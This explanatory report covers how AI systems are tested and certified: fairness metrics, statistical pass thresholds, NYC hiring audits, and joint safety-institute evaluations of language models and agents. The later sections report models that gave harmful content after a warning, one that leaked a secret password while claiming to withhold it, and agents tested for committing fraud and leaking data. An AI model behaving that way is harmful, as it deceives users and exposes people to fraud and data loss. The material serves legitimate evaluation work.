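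The criteria for fairness were even looser. The improved version identified the emotion correctly in 69.78% of female faces and 66.22% of male faces. By race, it was right for nearly 70% of the faces labelled Caucasian, 67% of those labelled Asian and 62% of those labelled African-American. The largest racial gap was 7.85 points, which Autischer and colleagues call "within an acceptable range". They don't give the range, so readers can't tell whether a gap of 9 points would have failed.

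The same researchers wrote the criteria, built the system and judged the result. They acknowledge this and say an independent assessor would provide additional validation. They stress that passing the catalogue's assessment isn't the same as complying with the AI Act, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and most of those standards are late.

### The result for people over 70

Accuracy was above 68% for people under 70 but only 45.61% for those over 70. This gap of at least 22 points is nearly three times the largest racial gap. The study nevertheless concludes that the demographic gaps are acceptable in every category it tested.

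Autischer and colleagues say they did not fix the problem because they couldn't find more training images of older people and because older people are not RIOT's main audience. They add that the problem would have to be solved before the system could be certified for other uses.

The catalogue lets an assessor accept a shortfall caused by a trade-off, for example when a change that makes a system fairer also makes it less accurate. The poor result here came from a lack of images, not a trade-off, so the assessor can't accept it on those grounds. The usual remedy would be to collect more images or limit where the system is used.

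RIOT's audience is a better reason, because an assessor using the catalogue judges a system within its application domain, meaning the inputs it is meant to handle correctly. If the researchers had declared that the domain ends at 70, the installation would need a notice or a version of the film that doesn't react to faces, because a visitor of 75 could still walk up to the camera. If older visitors are part of the domain, an assessor could reasonably apply the 60% minimum to every age group, and the system would fail. If the test contains few older people, their poor results barely affect the average, but the figure of 45.61% is also less certain.

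The pass is still defensible for RIOT, since the worst outcome for an older visitor is that the film misreads their emotions. But the pass depends on the researchers' decisions to apply the minimum to the average of all visitors and to treat people over 70 as marginal to the audience. Another assessor could use the same catalogue and test results, make either decision differently, and fail the system.

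### Two fairness metrics, two verdicts

The verdict on race also depends on how the assessor compares the groups. Suppose the assessor requires a ratio of at least 0.8, as in the loan example. The assessor could divide the lower accuracy by the higher, or the lower error rate by the higher. Both ratios measure whether the system works equally well for two groups, and both use the same predictions.

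| Groups compared | Difference in accuracy | Ratio of accuracies | Ratio of error rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Female and male | 3.56 points | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Caucasian and African-American | 7.85 points | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Under 70 and over 70 | At least 22 points | At most 0.67 | At most 0.59 |

The system passes on gender and fails on age by either ratio. On race, it passes if the assessor compares accuracies (about 70% and 62%) but fails if the assessor compares error rates (about 30% and 38%). The disagreement between the two ratios grows as systems improve. If one group had an accuracy of 99% and another 98%, the ratio of accuracies would be 0.99, but the second group's error rate would be twice as high.

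For a system that can harm people, error rates are probably more informative than accuracies, because the errors cause the harm. The software misreads African-American faces about a quarter more often than Caucasian ones, which someone who saw only the accuracies might not notice.

Equal accuracy can also hide errors that affect groups differently. In a hypothetical example, a security company uses the software to find angry people in a crowd and tests it on 100 calm and 100 angry faces from each of two groups.

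| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calm faces labelled angry | 32 | 60 |
| Angry faces labelled calm | 32 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 68% | 68% |

The system is fair by the standard of equal accuracy. But if guards stop everyone the software labels as angry, a calm person from group 2 is almost twice as likely to be stopped as a calm person from group 1, so the system would fail a standard of equal false-alarm rates. Autischer and colleagues report accuracy for each demographic group but not the types of error, so their results can't rule out this kind of difference.

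Fairness can also conflict with reliability. If accuracy for people under 70 were lowered until every age group was at 45.61%, the software would satisfy equal accuracy but miss the 60% minimum.

Poretschkin and colleagues list 19 definitions of fairness in the catalogue, including equal accuracy and equal false-alarm rates. They require the developer to justify the chosen definition and document how they handle any conflicts, but they don't rank the definitions. As the loan example showed, some of the definitions can't be satisfied at the same time when the groups differ, so the developer has to choose among them.

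### A law with a metric but no pass mark

For hiring software, New York City sets the metric by law. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*). The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. This makes the audits easier to compare than assessments in which each developer picks a metric. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still meet the audit requirement. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules let employers exclude some historical data if they disclose it, and leave many decisions about evidence and its interpretation to the auditor.

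Few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices to candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found reports from 18 and notices from 13. A missing report doesn't prove a violation, because the employer may not use such a tool. That also makes violations hard to detect. The state comptroller's office, in a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the city's enforcement agency had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI. The comptroller's December 2025 audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Langley reports that across 32 companies, the city had found one problem and the state auditors found at least 17. The two reviews differed this much even though the law doesn't require a tool's auditor to decide whether the tool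 is fair.

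## A statistical test of minimum performance

New York's hiring law sets a metric but no pass mark, and the Fraunhofer catalogue leaves both to the developer. The certification company TÜV AUSTRIA (separate from TÜV Rheinland, the company in the breast-implant case) also lets the developer choose the pass mark. But the developer must choose it before testing, base it on the risks, and show with a statistical test on fresh data that the system meets it. This gives assessors a rule for how much evidence a pass requires.

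*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the audit scheme that TÜV AUSTRIA began developing with Johannes Kepler University Linz in 2019. TÜV AUSTRIA published a first catalogue in 2021 and has since audited several AI systems already in use. The catalogue covers software security, ethics and data privacy, but its core is "functional trustworthiness". To demonstrate it, a developer needs a statistical definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements based on risk, and a test on independent samples from that domain.

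### The complaint about the draft AI Act

The idea comes from a critique of the draft EU AI Act by Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*. They complained that the draft demanded a huge volume of documentation but set no "testable quality requirements". They argued that nobody can predict how a large neural network will behave from its design. It may handle three or four inputs properly and fail on another that lies between them. The only way to learn how often it fails is to test it on randomly chosen cases, much as researchers measure a drug's efficacy in a randomised trial.

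Nessler and colleagues compare such a system to a knife for cutting vegetables that turns out to squash any cucumber that isn't straight. "Cutting vegetables" is an intended purpose, but it doesn't specify which vegetables to test. They would rather ask how likely the knife is to fail while someone prepares a meal in a private European household. The answer would probably be different in a restaurant kitchen.

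They also objected to the draft's rules on data. A balanced training set doesn't guarantee a balanced model, because training doesn't give every example equal influence. They would let developers select and alter training data freely, and would judge the finished model instead. For test data, they considered the phrase "sufficiently representative" meaningless unless the data is a random sample from a well-defined domain, drawn after training. They also rejected fixed test sets for certification, because information about such sets would eventually reach the people training the models.

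Doms worked for TÜV AUSTRIA, which sells this kind of assessment, so the critique wasn't disinterested. But the Irish Council for Civil Liberties also criticized the draft's approach to measurement. It objected in early 2022 that the draft relied incorrectly on accuracy metrics, which are often misleading, and Shrishak (2023) repeated the objection in *ICCL recommendations in European Commission’s AI standardisation request*.

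The final Act contains part of what the critics wanted. Providers must test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", according to the European Commission's *Article 9*. The 2021 proposal already had nearly the same wording, so this wasn't a concession. The Act doesn't specify values for the thresholds or how confident the tester must be, and it still uses the phrase "sufficiently representative".

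The European Commission's revised request for standards, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), goes a little further. It says the accuracy standard must make providers "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their accuracy metrics and levels. In the request, accuracy means the ability to perform the intended task, and the share of correct answers is only one possible metric, which partly addresses Shrishak's objection. The word "reliably" leaves room for a statistical test, but the standard is still at an early stage and it is unclear whether it will require one.

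### Describing the domain

Under the TÜV AUSTRIA scheme, the developer describes the intended use and operating conditions, the technical requirements for the inputs (such as photo resolution), and a procedure for drawing random cases. Another laboratory can use this procedure to repeat the test on new data and know which cases the result applies to.

Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that detects scratches on painted metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. If the tester picks parts at random, an accuracy of 80% could mean the system classifies every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the tester picks equal numbers of each colour, the same system scores only 50%, and a system that scores 80% must classify at least 60% of the red parts correctly. Both ways of sampling are legitimate, but a buyer who doesn't know which one the tester used can't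 interpret the score.

People can read the written definition differently. Schweighofer and colleagues borrow the "average informed user" from product liability law and take the true domain to be what reasonably informed users would collectively understand by the text. This should work well for metal parts but is harder to apply to loans, where a lender and a consumer group could both be well informed and still disagree about whether someone who became self-employed two months ago belongs to the domain.

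*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) is more pessimistic, arguing that "representativeness" has too many meanings for anyone to assess it precisely, and that users must restrict a model whose domain they don't fully know. Poretschkin and colleagues allow a qualitative argument when a developer can't measure how well the data cover the domain.

### From a risk to a limit

In ordinary engineering, a risk analyst usually takes a component's failure rate as given. Nessler and colleagues want the analyst to treat an AI model's failure rate as a target instead, and to set that target by working backwards from the harm.

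Suppose the factory also uses its system to find cracked parts. The factory makes 200,000 parts a year, of which 1%, or 2,000, have cracks. If the managers allow at most 20 cracked parts a year to reach customers, the system may miss at most 1% of the cracked parts. If they allow at most two, the limit is 0.1%.

The metric has to reflect the harm that errors would cause. Cracks are so rare that a system could miss most of them and still have high overall accuracy, so the factory needs a limit on missed cracks and probably another on false alarms. Schweighofer and colleagues call for a minimum, based on the business case, the law and a risk analysis, for every property that the developer can measure.

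### How many error-free cases are enough

Let *p* be the error rate, here the probability that the system misses a cracked part drawn at random from the domain. Nobody can observe *p* directly. The tester draws *n* cracked parts independently and counts the errors. The number of errors, *X*, follows a binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The last two factors give the probability of one particular sequence with *k* errors, and C(n, k) is the number of such sequences.

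To get an upper bound on *p*, the tester adds up the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to the *k* errors actually observed. This sum, P(X ≤ k), falls as *p* rises, because a worse system is less likely to make so few errors. The upper confidence bound, *u*, is the error rate at which the sum equals a small number α:

P(X ≤ k, if p = u) = α

With α = 0.05, a system with an error rate above *u* would perform this well in less than 5% of tests, so the tester rules those rates out. The system passes if *u* is no higher than the limit. A system with an error rate above the limit therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing. The 95% confidence describes how often the procedure goes wrong, and doesn't mean that a system that passed has a 95% chance of being good enough.

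The calculation is simplest when the system makes no errors, because the sum then has only one term, (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of *p* or more, the tester needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1%, this is −2.9957 divided by −0.01005, or 298.07, so the tester needs 299 cases without an error. For a limit of 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995. Dividing 3 by the limit gives a handy approximation.

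These are numbers of cracked parts, and only one part in 100 has a crack, so the factory would have to inspect about 29,900 parts to find 299. For the stricter limit it would have to inspect almost 300,000, more than it makes in a year. Nessler and colleagues accept that the effort will often be large. They allow testers to sample critical cases more often than they occur in practice, or to use some synthetic cases, if a precise mathematical argument justifies this.

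The test is impractical for very rare failures. To show that a system causes a fatal accident in fewer than one case in a million, a tester would need almost three million cases without a fatal accident.

### When the system makes some errors

A single error in 299 cases raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, so the system fails the 1% limit. The tester can plan a larger sample that allows for some errors. The last column below gives a system's chance of passing if its true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit.

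| Errors allowed | Cases needed for a 1% limit | Chance that a system with a 0.5% error rate passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |

The smallest test would therefore reject this good system nearly four times out of five, so failing it does not show that a system is bad. A developer with a good system has a reason to pay for a larger sample.

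The tester has to choose the sample size in advance. If the tester responded to one miss in 299 cases by adding another 174 and applying the second row of the table, the system would have two chances to pass. A system with an error rate of exactly 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Schweighofer and colleagues give an example with a minimum accuracy of 90%. A system that gets 94 of 100 cases right doesn't pass, because a system with exactly 90% accuracy would do at least this well 11.7% of the time. With 188 of 200 right, the accuracy is still 94%, but the probability falls to 3.2% and the system passes. An assessor who looked only at the accuracy would treat these two results the same.

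All of this assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the factory takes ten photos of each of 30 cracked parts, and the system gets all 300 right. If the system tends to get all ten photos of a part right or all ten wrong, the test effectively has only 30 cases, and the upper bound is 9.5% rather than 1%.

### Ten groups that must each pass

A system that passes on average can still fail for a small group, as with the red parts. Suppose the factory makes parts in ten colours and requires the system to miss at most 1% of the cracks in each colour. The factory now needs 299 cracked parts of each colour, or 2,990 in all.

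Ten tests also mean ten chances of a mistake. If the system's error rate is exactly 1% for every colour, it has about a 40% chance of passing for at least one of them. Schweighofer and colleagues mention the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. With α = 0.005, each colour needs 528 error-free cases, and the total rises to 5,280.

Whether the factory needs this correction depends on what the certificate covers. If the certificate lists the colours for which the system works, the correction is necessary, because any entry on the list could be wrong. If the factory gets a certificate only when all ten colours pass, 299 cases per colour are enough. A system that is inadequate for red parts would have to pass the red test to be certified, and its chance of doing so is at most 5% however many other tests there are.

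The larger problem with ten tests is that a good system will probably fail at least one. If a system's error rate is 0.1% for every colour, a tenth of the maximum allowed, it has a 74% chance of passing each test when no errors are allowed, but only a 5% chance of passing all ten. With 1,049 cases per colour and up to five errors allowed, it would pass all ten 99% of the time. But the factory would need 10,490 cracked parts, and would have to search more than a million parts to find them.

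### When the model changes

A test result applies only to the version tested, so Alder, the invented lender that retrains its mortgage model every quarter, could repeat the test for each new version. But a developer who keeps submitting inadequate models will eventually get one through. If all twelve versions in a three-year period had an error rate right at the limit, the chance that at least one would pass is about 46%.

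Schweighofer and colleagues propose two remedies. One is fixed-sequence testing, in which every version takes the full test at α = 0.05, but no version can pass after an earlier one has failed. This keeps the overall risk at 5%, because an inadequate version can pass only if the first inadequate one does. The rule would be harsh on a lender whose third model failed because of a bug, since none of its later models could pass.

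The fallback procedure is more forgiving. The developer divides the 5% among the planned versions, and when a version passes, its share is added to the next version's. If a lender plans five versions with 1% each and the third fails, the fourth can still be tested at its own 1%.

| Version | α | Error-free cases needed for a 1% limit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 459 | Pass |
| 2 | 2% | 390 | Pass |
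| 3 | 3% | 349 | Fail |
| 4 | 1% | 459 | Pass |
| 5 | 2% | 390 | Pass |

The lender has to decide in advance how to divide the 5%. With twelve equal shares, the first version would need 546 error-free cases instead of 299. The lender also needs new test data for each version, because developers who know why the third version failed could otherwise tune the fourth to the same cases.

Nessler and colleagues would allow a few small, controlled updates between assessments. They exclude systems that keep learning during use, because nobody can test in advance what such a system will become. Schweighofer and colleagues leave open how to preserve certified qualities when a customer adapts a model, and who is then legally responsible.

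### What the auditors found

The formulas work only if the test cases are new to the system and come from the domain where people will use it. Schweighofer and colleagues list typical mistakes from their audits, and many of them break one of these conditions. The list doesn't show how common each mistake is.

Data leakage makes a system look better than it is, because the system is trained with information it shouldn't have. Auditors found images from the same video in both the training and the test data, and found that developers had adjusted a whole dataset before splitting it. In the best-known example, the first version of a 2017 study on detecting pneumonia randomly split 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. X-rays of the same patients ended up in both the training and the test data, so the model could recognise the patient instead of the disease. When the researchers revised the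 split to keep each patient's X-rays on one side, performance fell.

Other developers had defined the domain badly. Developers of one kind of system intended it for all of Europe but trained and tested it on German, Austrian and Swiss data. Some developers used image filters to imitate difficult operating conditions instead of collecting real images, so neither the training nor the test included the real conditions.

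Auditors also found test sets that were too small, accuracy figures with no breakdown of the kinds of error, and unexamined biases. Some datasets underrepresented particular groups, and some developers saw systematic weaknesses in unusual cases but ignored them because the overall score was good. After release, some developers failed to notice that the inputs had changed, or kept no record of when the system switched to its backup procedure.

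An auditor can find most of these problems only by examining how the developer built the system. Data leakage, for example, would produce an excellent test result. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore call it an illusion that performance tests alone could establish the quality of an AI system, and they also want a management system such as ISO/IEC 42001.

### Robustness and drift

Schweighofer and colleagues define robustness as maintaining a certain level of performance when conditions depart from the application domain. The random sample can't measure this, because it comes from inside the domain. The developer has to define abnormal scenarios such as a dirty camera lens, collect cases of each, and test whether the system recognises them as abnormal. If the system flags all of 299 randomly drawn dirty-lens photos, the tester can be 95% confident that it would flag at least 99% of such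 photos. These tests cover only the scenarios that the developer thought to define.

In a deliberate attack, the attacker searches for the small change to an input that does the most damage, so it doesn't matter how unlikely that input is to occur at random. The scheme requires the developer to consider possible attacks and defences, and to try the best current attack methods on the model. Even if they all fail, the tests give no confidence bound on the chance that another method will succeed. Nessler and colleagues make the same point about chat assistants, whose users can keep rephrasing a request until they get what they want.

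The domain can also drift after the test. If labelled cases are too expensive to collect continuously, the scheme relies on monitoring the inputs, using this result:

|error in the new domain − error in the old domain| ≤ d

Here *d* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two domains' probabilities for any set of cases. Suppose the system's error rate was 1%, and 3% of its photos now come from a new kind of camera. Then *d* is 0.03, and the error rate can't exceed 4%. The true increase may be much smaller, so the developer should measure it on new labelled cases.

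This bound holds only while the correct answer for a given input stays the same. In a recession, Alder might receive applications that look like last year's from people who are now less likely to repay. Then *d* would be zero even as the model got worse. Alder could discover this only from repayments, which might take years to arrive. Schweighofer and colleagues list drift as an open problem, including the question of whether the domain has changed or the developer had described it too narrowly.

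### Testing the two lenders again

The scheme requires the developer to choose a definition of fairness and set a limit in advance, justify any changes made to the model to meet that limit, and document the results. Schweighofer and colleagues leave the question of what is fair to philosophy, law and politics.

Their approach still changes the results for Alder and for Birch, the other invented lender. Both passed their ISO/IEC 42001 audits with a measured difference in approval rates below their own limit. A statistical test would compare the limit with the upper confidence bound on the difference. For approval rates *a* and *b* and *n* applicants in each group, this is approximately

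a − b + 1.645 √(a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/n)

| | Alder | Birch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit | 2 points | 15 points |
| Measured difference, 1,000 applicants per group | 1.5 points | 13 points |
| Upper bound | 5.1 points | 16.6 points |
| Result | Fail | Fail |
| Applicants per group needed to pass with the same difference | About 52,000 | About 3,300 |

Both lenders now fail, because 1,000 applicants per group are too few to support either claim. With enough data both could pass, and Birch would need about a sixteenth as many applicants as the other lender. The test makes it much harder to pass by luck, but a loose limit is still easier to meet than a strict one.

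Schweighofer and colleagues say that developers can demand more certainty for critical requirements, depending on the residual risk they "are willing to bear". But the developers often bear little of it. If 20 cracked parts a year reach customers, the accidents happen to the customers, who might have accepted only two such parts a year.

### A broader scheme from Switzerland

In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues presented a certification scheme from a Swiss project at SAIA 2024, a symposium on scaling up AI assessments. They developed it with the certification company CertX from 38 laws, standards and guidance documents. The scheme has 139 objectives and 260 "means of compliance", which are processes, documents or technical methods that help show that a system meets an objective.

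Reliability has 36 objectives and 105 means of compliance, almost three per objective, while human oversight has 62 objectives and only 65 means. The researchers identified 95 technical methods and chose 50 for practical trials. They report testing their methods and workflow on two image-recognition systems, one for classifying skin lesions and one for detecting vehicles on construction sites. Their paper gives no scores or verdicts for either system, so the trials are some evidence that assessors can run the methods, but not that two assessors would agree on a result.

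The Swiss scheme covers more methods than the statistical test does, but it defines a pass less precisely. To meet one objective, for example, the applicant defines suitable performance metrics, justifies choosing them and defines the expected performance. TÜV AUSTRIA's approach would add a sampling procedure, a minimum performance level and a limit on the chance of a wrong pass. Forster and colleagues postponed fairness to a later version of the scheme and note that fairness has no universally accepted metrics.

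They also automated the technical tests. Whenever a developer changes the code or the data, the software retrains and re-evaluates the model. This is useful for catching mistakes early, but a developer who reruns a test after every change and submits the first version to pass faces an extreme form of the multiple-testing problem. The two schemes would combine well if developers used the automated tests during development and an assessor kept separate, unseen data for the final verdict.

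### Requirements without an error rate

Schweighofer and colleagues acknowledge that some requirements need a qualitative assessment. Their example is user controllability, a person's ability to intervene in time. A tester could press the factory's stop button 299 times and show that it almost always works. But human oversight also depends on whether the inspector notices a problem, has the authority to stop production, and still pays attention after six months without an error.

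Researchers could partly measure human oversight, for instance by secretly adding cracked parts that the system has approved to an inspector's work and counting how many the inspector catches. The result would describe only that inspector under those conditions, and the factory would still have to decide how many catches count as oversight. Similarly, a tester can partly measure transparency by counting how many loan applicants correctly answer questions about why a lender refused them, but the score depends on the questions. An applicant who wants to appeal needs to understand different things from one who wants to improve the next application.

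These limits matter for how people read the certificate. TÜV AUSTRIA tells users that the certificate offers certainty about the "quality, safety and suitability" of an application. Schweighofer and colleagues more cautiously describe it as a statement that a system meets the catalogue's requirements, and say that the scheme is neither accredited nor a substitute for the assessment the AI Act requires.

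## Testing language models with benchmarks and joint exercises

TÜV AUSTRIA's statistical test relies on random cases from a defined application domain, and a general-purpose language model has no such domain. The same model can help a child with homework, summarise a contract and run commands on a server. Nobody can describe in advance all the requests it will receive, so testers can't draw a random sample of them.

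Testers therefore mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They can still calculate a binomial bound from a benchmark score, but the bound applies only to the pool of tasks the benchmark came from, and only if the benchmark's tasks were drawn from it at random. For example, a model that solves 94% of school maths problems may be much worse at giving tax advice.

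Because language models have no fixed domain, the right answer can also change with the setting. In a joint exercise described below, Canadian testers graded answers to a prompt about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The prompt was meant to catch copyright misuse, but the poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt didn't test for misuse there.

### From a prompt to a score

GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, is a set of school maths word problems. The tester sends each problem to the model, perhaps after a few worked examples. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program extracts the final number and compares it with the correct one. The score is the share of answers that match.

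Each step involves choices. The prompt may or may not tell the model to reason step by step. The temperature setting controls how randomly the model chooses words, so a model can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. A limit on tokens (words or parts of words) caps the length of the answer, and if it is too low, the model stops before it reaches the final number. The extraction program can also miss a correct answer in an unexpected format.

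Testers can score multiple-choice questions without asking the model to write an answer. A program reads the probability that the model assigns to each option and picks the most probable one. Raza and colleagues note that this method is deterministic, while written answers depend on the sampling settings and the step that extracts the answer, and that the same model can score differently under the two methods. They want evaluators to specify the method in advance and record the settings.

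### Three laboratories and one model

In late 2024, three government institutes that test advanced AI, from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore, ran the same benchmarks on Meta's Llama-3.1 405B model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the results.

| Laboratory | GSM8K, correct answers | SQuAD2.0, F1 score |
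| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three laboratories gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore's first result was still more than six points below the American one. The laboratories shared their code, read the transcripts together, and found that they had set different token limits and extracted the answers differently. After they aligned both, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Someone who had seen only Singapore's first report would have had no reason to suspect the score.

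If a standard had required 95%, Singapore's verdict would have changed from fail to pass without any change to the model. The UK's result would still have been a narrow fail. That remaining gap could be due to chance or to the worked examples, since only the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight.

SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer. Its F1 score combines precision and recall, so an answer loses points for both wrong and missing words. Here the laboratories varied the prompts on purpose. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions, while the American team had the model reason step by step and spent time tuning detailed instructions to the benchmark. The American score was more than nine points higher than the British score.

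The British and American margins of error are both below half a point, but they cover only random variation within one laboratory's set-up. They do not account for the very different score that another reasonable set-up would produce. Neither score is wrong. The American figure is closer to what the model can do for someone who writes careful prompts, and the British figure is closer to what a casual user would get. A test procedure has to specify which of these to measure.

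### A change of grader

A program can check a maths answer, but deciding whether an answer to a question about tax fraud is harmful takes judgement. Testers often give this job to another language model because human reviewers are slower and more expensive.

The network compared human and model graders in an exercise on multilingual safety, which it presented in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The participants tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Japanese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated over 6,000 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). Singapore ran the main tests and used a third model to grade the answers. People who knew each language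 then graded the same answers.

One model's Japanese results show how much the grader can matter. A buyer might require at least 85% of answers to be acceptable.

| 400 answers in the Japanese test | Judge model | Human graders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptable | 359 | 319 |
| Unacceptable | 41 | 81 |
| Share acceptable | 89.75% | 79.75% |
| Result with a minimum of 85% | Pass | Fail |

A statistical test doesn't solve this problem. If the 400 prompts are a random sample, the judge model's grades give 95% confidence that the true share is above about 87%, while the human grades give 95% confidence that it is below about 83%. Adding more prompts would only increase the statistical confidence in these opposite verdicts.

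In all 40 disagreements, the judge model accepted an answer that people rejected. The most common reason for disagreement across the exercise was that an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In a French test, the model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it couldn't reveal the password, but that the password was not "Delta012". The judge model classified the secret as safe even though the reply contained the password.

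The Japanese team considered the judge model promising as a screening tool because it never rejected an answer that people accepted. Screening with it would save little work here, since people would still have to check the 359 answers it accepted. But the judge and the human graders ranked the two tested models in the same order. The other model had 97.25% acceptable answers according to the judge and 92.5% according to people. A buyer who only wanted the safer model would have chosen the same one from either set of grades.

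The human grades are an imperfect reference point. The Japanese graders could see which model had written each answer and how the judge model had graded it, which may have influenced them. In the Korean tests, four reviewers sometimes disagreed significantly, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. When a model gave similar answers in English and French about disabling copyright protection, only the English grader found the answer too vague to be useful to a criminal.

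Over the whole exercise, judge and human grades differed by more than 5% in six of the ten languages, and by 18.9% in Japanese. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) concludes that the grading rules need refining, because reviewers found them open to interpretation even within one language. The members agreed on prompts and software before a separate set of cybersecurity tests, which saved them much of the time they had spent reconciling results in the pilot.

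### Testing agents

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as email or a command line, to carry out a task in several steps. The network's next exercise tested agents, and the network published the first results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

The full report is *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). In one part, two agents each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks tested whether the agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Depending on the language, one agent passed 33% to 57% of the tasks and the other 14% to 35%. Two judge models' grades differed from the human graders' on 15% to 41% of tasks, partly because they applied different definitions of failure. For example, when an agent began a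 malicious task and then paused to ask for clarification, the human graders failed it for partial compliance, but some judge models passed it because it hadn't finished the task.

The other part covered cybersecurity. Testers from the UK, the EU and Australia gave two models ten attempts at each of 119 hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, and then changed one setting at a time.

| Change | Effect on success |
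| --- | --- |
| Higher temperature | Clear decline for one model, little effect on the other |
| Different instructions to the agent | No significant effect |
| Removing one of the tools | No significant effect |
| Doubling the token limit to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Ten attempts instead of five | Little further reduction in uncertainty |

These results are more reassuring than the pilot's because several choices that could have mattered didn't. But the findings may not apply to other agents. Removing a tool probably had little effect because the two main tools could do many of the same things, and a more capable agent might have made better use of the extra tokens. Seah and colleagues therefore recommend testing the settings on a few representative tasks before each full evaluation.

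The number of attempts also matters because results vary between them. On the easier benchmark, one model solved 45 of the 79 puzzles in some attempts but not in others. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt has an average score of 20%, but an 89% chance of solving the puzzle at least once in ten independent attempts. The average is more useful to a company that needs reliable work, and the higher figure to someone worried about a hacker who can keep trying.

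Errors in the test caused some failures. One puzzle's instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files or timeouts, in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. Many of these puzzles could still be solved another way, but the scores may understate what the models could do.

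The network's exercises reveal less about reproducibility than their size suggests. Singapore ran the main tests in the multilingual exercise and in the fraud and leakage part of the agent exercise, so the published results from these tests mostly compare graders, languages and models rather than laboratories. The three-laboratory pilot comes closest to showing whether different laboratories get the same result. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines each institute's role in the exercises, found no later published exercise.

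### Does the benchmark measure what its name says?

Even if every laboratory got the same score, the benchmark might not measure the property it is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how well researchers support the claim that a benchmark measures what it is supposed to. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and screening with a small language model left 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

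The experts answered 21 questions about each article, including how it defined the concept, chose the tasks and scored the answers.

| Practice | Share of the 445 articles |
| --- | --- |
| Defined the concept they measured | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Chose at least some tasks by random sampling | 17.1% |
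| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions counted in the first figure were contested, so that figure is less encouraging than it looks. "Harmlessness", for example, has no definition that most researchers accept. The last figure means that about five in six articles compared models without showing whether the differences could be due to chance.

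These shares are somewhat uncertain. For 46 articles, a second expert repeated the review, and the agreement between experts was 0.52 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without a conference paper, and those benchmarks may be better or worse than the ones it covers.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Researchers should define the concept they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative tasks, and state the limits of any data they reuse. They should also check whether the tasks have leaked into training data, report uncertainty, analyse the errors, and explain why the benchmark is a valid measure. The limits of reused data matter, for example, when a benchmark takes questions from an exam that students sit without a calculator.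 The numbers in those questions keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score may not predict how it handles larger numbers.

This advice would make benchmarks much better, but it can't settle the contested definitions. Two teams could follow all eight recommendations and still fail different models because they define harmlessness differently.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models in a similar order. The researchers excluded eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because the rankings depended heavily on the format of the prompts. Among the rest, safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models differently. A shared scoring format (multiple choice, exact match or a judge model) predicted similar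 rankings better than a shared concept did.

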